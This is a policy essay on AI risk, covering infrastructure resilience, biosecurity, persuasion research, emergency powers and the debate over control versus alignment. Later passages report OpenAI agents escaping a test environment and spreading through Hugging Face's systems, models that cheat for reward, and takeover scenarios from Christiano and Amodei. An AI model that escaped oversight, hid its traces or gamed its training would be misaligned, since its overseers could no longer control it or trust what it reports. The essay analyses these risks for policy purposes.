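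Defenders can examine their own source code, test a program before releasing it and protect every user with one fix. If they get the best models first, they can also remove flaws before most attackers can find them. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but it considers the present dangerous because people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

VulnCheck credited Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but attacks can go unnoticed, most of Anthropic's findings are still secret, and these figures do not cover flaws that attackers found with their own AI.

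Neither attackers nor defenders have a general advantage. The time between discovering a flaw and installing the patch matters most, and it differs enormously between organisations. A browser that updates itself overnight is probably getting safer, but a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing patches is getting more dangerous to keep on a network. Finding more of the scanner's flaws doesn't help the hospital, which has to limit what an intruder can reach through it. Operators of much of the world's infrastructure have to do the same.

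### Running a waterworks by hand

In July 2026 the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency warned of attacks on the small computers that control pumps and valves at water utilities in at least seven states. Blaze Media's opinion column *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026) reports that attackers in Minnesota locked out operators at more than thirty local services, causing flooding and loss of pressure. The column does not link these attacks to AI. Similar damage could result if AI makes such attacks easier or if a utility gives an AI system control of its pumps.

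*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mainly about the risks of infrastructure coming to rely on AI. Operators increasingly use AI to manage power grids, keep transport safe and protect communications. AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure can spread in both directions. As AI gradually replaces staff, fewer people will be able to intervene. Pendleton and colleagues compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a security problem they still struggle with. They want operators to build in resilience now, before changing course becomes too expensive. This is a good argument about timing, because keeping control-room staff costs an operator less than replacing them after dismissing them.

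Before choosing safeguards, an operator has to decide what it must keep running. PCAST (2024), a council of scientists that advises the US president, called for "minimum viable delivery objectives", the least service people must still receive in a crisis. A water company might promise to maintain enough pressure for hospitals and fire hydrants at all times, even if it cannot send bills for a month.

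*Separation of systems* comes first because it can keep an intruder away from the pumps. The company runs its control equipment on a different network from its office computers. A one-way link can let the office read the water pressure without being able to change it. But a supplier can no longer fix a pump remotely, so staff are tempted to add a connection and forget about it. Anthropic believed its test machines were isolated when they were not, and a utility can make the same mistake, so somebody has to test the separation regularly. AI gives staff another reason to connect the networks, because a model that saves energy by adjusting pumps needs live data and permission to act. The company can let the model adjust pumps within limits that a simple separate device enforces.

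*Manual fallback* keeps an essential service running if an attacker or a fault gets past other defenses. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. This worked because the switches could still be operated manually and the staff knew how to do it. An automated waterworks could preserve this ability by running manually for one shift a month, though it would have to pay for staff it seldom needs.

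A second supplier can also keep a service running if the first fails, provided that the two are independent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* warns that seemingly separate suppliers may depend on the same AI model or cloud company. A water company that buys leak detection from one firm and pump control from another should therefore ask both which model they use and where it runs.

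Several failures in November 2026 showed how widely disruption can spread through a shared system. Eurasia Review's *Digital Failures Cross Borders, Who Has the Authority To Intervene?* reports that a flood of connection attempts disrupted US air traffic communications and stopped flights, and that a software fault at JPMorgan Chase could delay payments at other banks. Nobody has shown that AI caused either. Karas said the total number of outages that week was only slightly higher than usual, so these cases illustrate dependence on shared systems but don't show that it is getting worse.

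AI companies are themselves becoming shared suppliers. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) covers a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate the sector as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. This would bring federal help, but a hospital that relies on a single model would still have no backup when that model failed.

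*Recovery drills* test whether an organisation can return to normal. In a timed exercise, staff restore a system from backups and check the result. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes restoring an AI service from restoring justified confidence in its decisions, which also requires keeping earlier versions of the model and records of its decisions. Recovery systems can also cause faults. In November, a problem in the disaster-recovery system of Workday, which runs personnel software for many employers, left inconsistencies in live data. A drill would miss such inconsistencies if it checked only that the system was running again.

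Most utilities lack money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026), a US think tank, describes the defenders of critical infrastructure as often "cyber-poor". IST's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* adds that good solutions will often have little to do with cybersecurity, which is encouraging for a small town that can afford a hand-operated valve but not a security team. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on conversations with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. The industry would benefit from more spending on security, but its report reaches much the same conclusion as IST, that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

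### Stopping an epidemic early

The worst biological harm would be a deliberate epidemic. AI might contribute by guiding someone through laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *DNA-synthesis screening* acts before anyone falls ill. When a laboratory orders custom-made DNA, a company that screens compares the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and has a specialist review anything suspicious. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason for its order still receives it, after some delay.

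Some large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but many countries do not require screening, so a customer refused by one company can look for another that does not check. A company that screens bears the cost and may lose business to one that does not, just as a careful AI developer may lose business to a less careful one. The main obstacle is therefore getting every supplier to screen. The software also has to keep improving. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could evade screening tools, and suppliers' updates have closed much of that gap but not all.

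If screening fails, *disease surveillance* can help detect an outbreak sooner. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and laboratories test sewage for genetic traces of pathogens, which can reveal an infection before patients seek help. If cases double every week, an outbreak detected three weeks earlier is one-eighth the size. But early detection is useful only if a health authority is prepared to act on a few ambiguous samples.

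The last line of defence is a stockpile of *countermeasures*, such as vaccines, medicines and protective equipment. A vaccine may work against only one disease, and planners may stockpile the wrong one. Good masks protect against nearly anything that spreads through the air, but they expire, and governments lose interest in replacing them. The US distributed tens of millions of high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

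In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a test that may help with such choices. They favour policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Sewage monitoring and masks do well on this test because they also help against ordinary epidemics. A vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet made does badly, though a government might still want it if the disease would be severe enough.

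### What 153 beginners managed in a laboratory

AI models' high scores on written biology tests do not show that the models help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

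The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help them.

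AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, although chance could explain the gap. Those who used AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

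Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. An industry body that represents AI developers helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last fifteen days, and even that model is now several generations old. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and better models might avoid these errors. The trial gave participants only four hours of training, and people have since had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the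 worst case. The result also does not show how AI would help a trained biologist, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

In the trial, the researchers supplied the DNA and a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain both, which supports screening regardless of what the models can now do.

### Why an unlabelled photograph proves little

AI makes it cheap to produce a false video of a politician, a cloned voice that asks a grandmother for money, or thousands of invented eyewitnesses. The first countermeasure, applied when content is created, is a *provenance label*, a signed record attached to a file that states which camera or program made it and how it was edited. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has tampered with the record. But a screenshot does not include the record, and many websites remove it when a user uploads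 a picture.

A *watermark* is a pattern that an AI system hides in the image, sound or text itself, so it can survive some copying. Reading it usually requires the developer's tool, so a newspaper may need a different tool for each developer's products. People who run open-weight models can leave the watermark out, and short texts have little room for one.

*Detection* tools look for signs of AI in files that carry no label or watermark. They can help a newsroom decide what to investigate, but they miss some AI-generated files, wrongly flag some human-made ones, and need updating as models improve. These errors can harm people, for example when a school punishes a pupil for an essay she wrote herself.

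Labels help much more once nearly everyone uses them. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 pictures on a news site are real and 100 are fake, and that no fake carries a valid label. If cameras label 10 per cent of the real pictures, 810 real ones and 100 fakes have no label. An unlabelled picture then has an 11 per cent chance of being fake, barely more than the 10 per cent for any picture. If cameras label 95 per cent of the real pictures, only 45 real ones are unlabelled, and the chance rises to 69 per cent. Camera makers, software companies and websites all have to take part before the public gets most of the benefit, so none of them gains much by going first.

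Labels also don't prevent fraud by phone. Anthropic reports that a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake calls to try to obtain a transfer of $1.5 million. The bank was a Glasswing partner, and Mythos helped its staff detect and stop the fraud. A bank without such a model can call the customer back on a number it already has.

### When an AI argues its case

A chatbot can mislead people without forging anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from AISI and Oxford, published the study in June and later added a follow-up. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

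In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and the best of them received a £10 bonus. The other groups of persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

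| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

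The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

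Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. However, an election campaign might need the effect to last only a few days, and people who talk to a chatbot every day could be persuaded repeatedly, which the study did not examine. The study also paid participants to give a stranger their attention, which most campaigns can't do.

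The study leaves most defences untested. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the study cannot show whether labels help. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The researchers also did not warn participants beforehand, check claims during the conversation, or present the opposing case afterwards. Slowing the AI down removed its lead over the coached debaters, but the researchers could do this only because they controlled the AI. A company could slow down its own chatbot, but a campaign running an open-weight model would have no reason to. Since participants were so bad at recognising false claims, the most useful next experiment would show half the participants a fact check before their final rating.

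## Preparing governments for an AI emergency

If an attack disables hospitals, banks and water companies on the same night, only a government has the authority to decide which to help first and whether to switch off a system they all use. Each organisation can handle other tasks itself, such as restoring backups or calling customers. Governments already plan for floods, epidemics and power cuts, but in an AI emergency officials may also have to act for days without knowing whether the cause is a crime, an attack by another country or an accident at a company.

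### Six decisions to make beforehand

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a dozen hospitals lose access to their patient records and two banks can no longer make payments. Engineers see administrator accounts being created faster than they can delete them, and nobody knows who or what is responsible.

The law has to name the person who can declare an emergency, and a deputy in case that person cannot be reached. It should define the trigger by what has stopped working, for example emergency care in more than one region. If officials first had to show that an AI system was responsible, they might have to wait a long time to declare an emergency. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to recognise them as its own.

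One official must also lead the response and settle disagreements between agencies. A cybersecurity agency understands the networks, a health ministry the hospitals and an AI institute the models, but they may disagree about whether to disconnect a hospital from a system its doctors are still using. Governments often assign the lead by cause, with the police handling crimes and the armed forces handling foreign attacks. The cause of an AI emergency may be unclear at first, so governments need a default leader who stays in charge until it is known.

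Developers can answer questions that nobody else can, such as whether the agents run on their model, what the model can do without its safeguards, where other copies are running and who can stop them. Cloud companies can say who is renting the machines involved. Existing reporting laws mostly give developers several days to report, so a government needs a separate power to demand answers within hours. It also needs a night-time contact at each company and a secure way to receive passwords and details of unrepaired flaws. Companies should have a duty to search for the answers as well as reply. If an official had phoned OpenAI on 14 July, the company would probably have said, and believed, that its agents were not involved.

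Officials also need to know what they may shut down and under which law. A legislature could authorise several kinds of order, because a single power to "switch off AI" would be too broad.

| Order | Who carries it out | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the passwords and keys the agents are using | Hospitals and banks | Staff who use the same ones lose access |
| Isolate particular machines | Cloud company | Other customers' work may stop |
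| Halt one model's training or internal use | Developer | Research stops, and careless staff may destroy evidence |
| Suspend a model for all customers | Developer | Every service built on it stops, perhaps including other hospitals |
| Disconnect a whole network | Network operator | Healthy services on the network fail too |

To choose quickly between the last three orders, an official needs a list of the essential services that depend on each widely used model. Someone has to compile this list in advance and keep it up to date. None of these orders will reach privately run open-weight models, and a government can rarely enforce an order abroad.

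The first public message should say which services are down, what people can do instead and what officials do not yet know. A wrong guess about the culprit is hard to withdraw, and dangerous if it names another country. Since AI can clone a minister's voice, people also need to know beforehand where genuine messages will appear, and at least one of those places has to work without the internet. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reports that a committee of the House of Lords, the UK's upper house, wants the government to drop its plan to switch off television broadcasts from ground transmitters, partly for this reason.

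The last decision is how the powers end. This is the most disputed of the six, because a government that has found a power useful has little reason to give it up.

### How wide should emergency powers be?

The main argument for emergency powers is speed. The agents at Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than a day, and no legislature can pass a law in that time. Voluntary cooperation may be enough if the developer can be reached, is willing to help and knows that its model is involved. Otherwise, an official without legal powers can only ask the developer to act. Clear powers can also help a company that wants to cooperate. A cloud company that disconnects a customer at an official's informal request may be breaking its contract, but a lawful order would protect it.

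The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that an AI emergency might require US state governors to use special powers, but worries that fear of AI will make such powers seem normal before an emergency happens. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely. Legislatures wrote many state emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and often included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

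The institute proposes limits of three kinds:

- *Trigger.* A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a developer's internal warning that no outsider had examined.
- *Approval.* A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
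- *Duration and scope.* A declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would list the powers available for AI incidents, leaving out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

COVID-19 is the institute's main precedent. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also adopted limits. These reforms were more partisan than they needed to be because they came after governors had already used their emergency powers.

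The limits on approval and duration are easy to accept because they would not hinder the response in the first days of a crisis. The trigger is more difficult because, although the institute says its reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours, independent findings are rarely available that soon. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, came out six weeks afterwards. A legislature could solve this with two stages. Visible damage to essential services would justify narrow orders for 72 hours, and officials would need an independent finding to extend them. A developer's own warning should also be enough to justify a short order that covers only its systems. If a company says it cannot stop its own model, waiting for confirmation could allow serious harm, while a mistaken order would mostly inconvenience that company.

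Strict limits on emergency powers can also fail if the government uses a different law. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has limits much like those the Cato Institute wants. Emergency regulations made under it lapse after 30 days, or seven days after being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. A legislature that limits emergency powers over AI should therefore check which older laws would let officials do the same things with less scrutiny.

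### Fourteen hours of games

A government can find some of the gaps in its plans by having people role-play an emergency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that the organisation ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that considers security questions for the US president.

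In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about its safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players identified five main problems:

- The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against a fast campaign of several kinds at once.
- Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, so players struggled to decide who was responsible while the answer was still useful.
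- State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved.
- The United States and its allies lacked ways to identify the attacker and respond together.
- Hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

A game is good at revealing that informed people under time pressure disagree about who decides, or do not know whom to call. A problem such as a missing telephone number only has to come up once to be found. But a game cannot show how likely its scenario is, because the designers chose it, or how the public would behave. RAND's point about distrust may well be right, but it is the players' opinion of Americans, and no members of the public took part. All seven games used the same scenario, so a problem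 that came up every time may come partly from how RAND wrote it. A law student playing a cabinet secretary may also be slower than a real one, or bolder because nothing is at stake.

The games support some of RAND's recommendations more directly than others. The players' confusion directly supports written plans for AI incidents, a named leader for events that cross state lines, and agreements made with developers before a crisis. RAND also recommends worker retraining and export controls, which may be good policies, but two hours of play could hardly test them. The scenario involves a foreign government exploiting hostility to AI, so the games are weaker evidence about agents that escape from a developer. To prepare for such an escape, a government could run its own exercise at night, in which the real office-holders have to get answers from the developers' duty staff.

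### British and American readiness

The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) covers *Are we ready?*, a report that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published on 16 November after a nine-month inquiry. The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, warned that a cyberattack can quickly lead to a power cut, then a transport shutdown, then empty shop shelves. Nine retailers sell about 95 per cent of Britain's food, so a few failures could affect nearly everyone.

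The committee names malicious AI activity among the threats that ministers should discuss more openly with the public. It also warns that AI could make cyber threats larger and more complex, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. London Business News' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’* reports that existing plans cannot handle, for example, an AI-driven cyberattack at the same time as interrupted water supplies, a biological hazard and collapsing infrastructure. In these warnings, AI makes familiar emergencies worse. Officials who planned only for such emergencies would know to call the cybersecurity agency, but might have no way to make a developer search its own systems.

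Several of the committee's proposals would help in an emergency, whatever its cause. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) describes proposals for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a chief resilience officer, an annual statement by the prime minister, and a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests. The local forums that coordinate emergency work would also get legal status and stable funding. Parliament could hold the dedicated minister responsible for preparation, but the government would still have to say whether that minister also commands the response.

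The Cabinet Office said it would review the report. It pointed to Albiston Shadow, an exercise planned for 2027 that will test the response to *hybrid attacks*, the mixture of hacking, sabotage and propaganda that RAND's players also faced. The government calls it the largest home defence exercise in recent history, according to London Business News' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. Officials also have material for an AI version, because in July the Government Office for Science produced five AI scenarios for testing policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Outside pressure has continued since the Lords reported. In December the Institute for Government, a London think tank, addressed *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) to Andy Burnham's government.

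The official US plan for the most severe cyberattacks is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first issued in 2016. Under the presidential directive behind it, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) leads help for the victims, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. This division of roles suits an attack by a gang or a foreign state better than one by escaped AI agents, because the agents' developer is both the source of the attack and the party best able to stop it. CISA issued a playbook in January 2025 on sharing information about AI security incidents, and joined NIST and NSA in issuing the October 2026 guidance for operators. Both are voluntary, so neither lets an official order a shutdown.

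American emergency powers are also looser than British ones. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define what counts as one. The emergency lasts a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision. A declaration gives the president only the powers that other laws attach to it, so Congress could still pass a narrow law for AI.

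The evidence does not show which country is better prepared, because a parliamentary inquiry examined Britain's actual plans, whereas players in RAND's exercise imagined an American response. But both the inquiry and the exercise point to similarly poor coordination between national officials and the local officials who may face the emergency first, which governments could fix without predicting how AI will develop.

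### A line between Washington and Beijing

If the patient records in the example were in Shanghai and the agents in California, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American machines and might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also established a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications too, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

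InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

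With Triolo's threshold, officials would use the channel fairly often, so a duty officer would have handled minor cases before a serious one arrived. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly urges the two governments to form a habit of talking first. But a rival would learn something from every notice about what a country's developers are testing and which flaws their agents have found. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could start with a low threshold and a short notice that gives only the time, the affected system and the addresses of the machines involved. The victim could check these against its own logs, which would make it harder for a government to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

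Governments can share information only about incidents they know of. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. In the Hugging Face case, Washington would at first have had nothing to share, even over a perfect channel. But if the victim had been Chinese and had seen where the traffic came from, Beijing could have used the channel to ask Washington about it.

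By late November the channel had made little visible progress. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, as they already had by September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. As of 20 November there was no known public report that the channel was operating or that either country had used it.

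A direct line between two capitals also leaves out other countries. Australia waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker from China who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked an American model for help finding buyers. In such a case, South Korea would need its own contacts in both countries.

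### What AI companies are planning for

Curi reported in Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt against them after a disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning concentrated on educating members of Congress. They saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

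OpenAI said that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. The article does not name the insiders or say how many there were, so their forecast is weak evidence about the date. They see test results that outsiders do not, but they may also benefit if politicians feel that time is short. Some security specialists are less worried. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

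The company planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the Democrats did win both chambers on 3 November. The planners also expected obstacles, including divisions among Democrats, an economy that depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

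If Congress waits for a disaster before legislating, it will probably choose from whatever drafts are ready, and companies will have helped to prepare many of them. Companies can legitimately prepare for hostile legislation, and their engineers may know better than any legislator which rules would work. One proposal with support from both parties would require a kill switch for advanced AI, although experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is feasible. Committees could hold hearings now, before there is pressure for a quick vote, on who may order a shutdown and when the order expires. They could also ask companies for the parts of their exercises that a government would need in an emergency, starting with the names of the people who can stop each model.

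## Dividing effort between alignment, control, resilience and slower development

A legislature that writes its AI law before a disaster still has to decide whether the law should mainly fund alignment research, require control measures, strengthen hospitals and utilities, or slow the development of more capable systems. These tasks compete only partly, because a hospital that buys backups could not do alignment research instead, and a developer that holds back a model could not install patches in every hospital. But skilled people and political attention are scarce, and experts who have studied the same incidents disagree about which task should get more of them.

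### The case for control

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that extra investment in control will probably do more good than extra investment in alignment. They start from the Hugging Face attack, which known control methods would have prevented if OpenAI had applied them. They conclude that companies have neglected control, which suggests that more money spent on it would achieve a lot.

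They do not think existing methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want research on better ones, work to turn that research into usable tools, and changes inside companies to make sure people use the tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on what they call the *continuity hypothesis*, the prediction that systems will misbehave visibly on a small scale before they can do serious harm. The agents at Hugging Face fit this prediction, since they were bad at hiding their traces and caused a public outcry but little damage. They also deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify the specific harms it could do, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each one.

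The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. The best argument against relying on control alone is that it works only while people can tell what a system is doing. In July, OpenAI closed the only route out of its test environment that it knew about, and its agents found another the next day. A more capable system might find routes that its overseers would not recognise even after it had used them.

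Early warnings are also useless if nobody acts on them, and OpenAI missed several. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens their case for relying on control but strengthens their case for liability and for standards on how companies are run, neither of which requires new science.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano is less confident that warnings will come in time. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and no person or government could stop them.

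His first premise is that AI will soon speed up AI research as it has already sped up mathematics. His second is that training produces models that pursue high scores and cheat to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

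Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also gives about a one in three chance of *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports these numbers.

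Christiano wants developers to slow down now rather than later, by pausing progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. A developer may one day want to hold back a dangerous model, but its security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the model or the methods behind it. If that happened, the developer would lose its lead without containing the danger.

Someone who accepts the continuity hypothesis can reply that a pause now would come too early, because political support may not last and researchers could learn more from later models that are closer to the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection to a long pause. It is weaker against Christiano's point about security, because protecting model weights takes time and is worth doing whether the risk of a takeover is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

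### Amodei's year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. He worries that AI is increasingly building its own successors, and that the next swarm of misaligned agents will be more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He thinks such a swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

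In 2023, Amodei thought the pause others were calling for made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models can cheat and deceive, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two and they spent it on alignment. His essay links to an open letter on pacing from employees of AI companies. The letter is evidence that people beyond a few executives share the concern, but not that his plan would work.

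The plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already committed to having. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of agreement are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

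Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Older models could keep speeding up research during the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

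In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so a regulator that judges models one by one may end up approving dangerous work. If they are right, Amodei's plan needs better tests before a regulator is set up.

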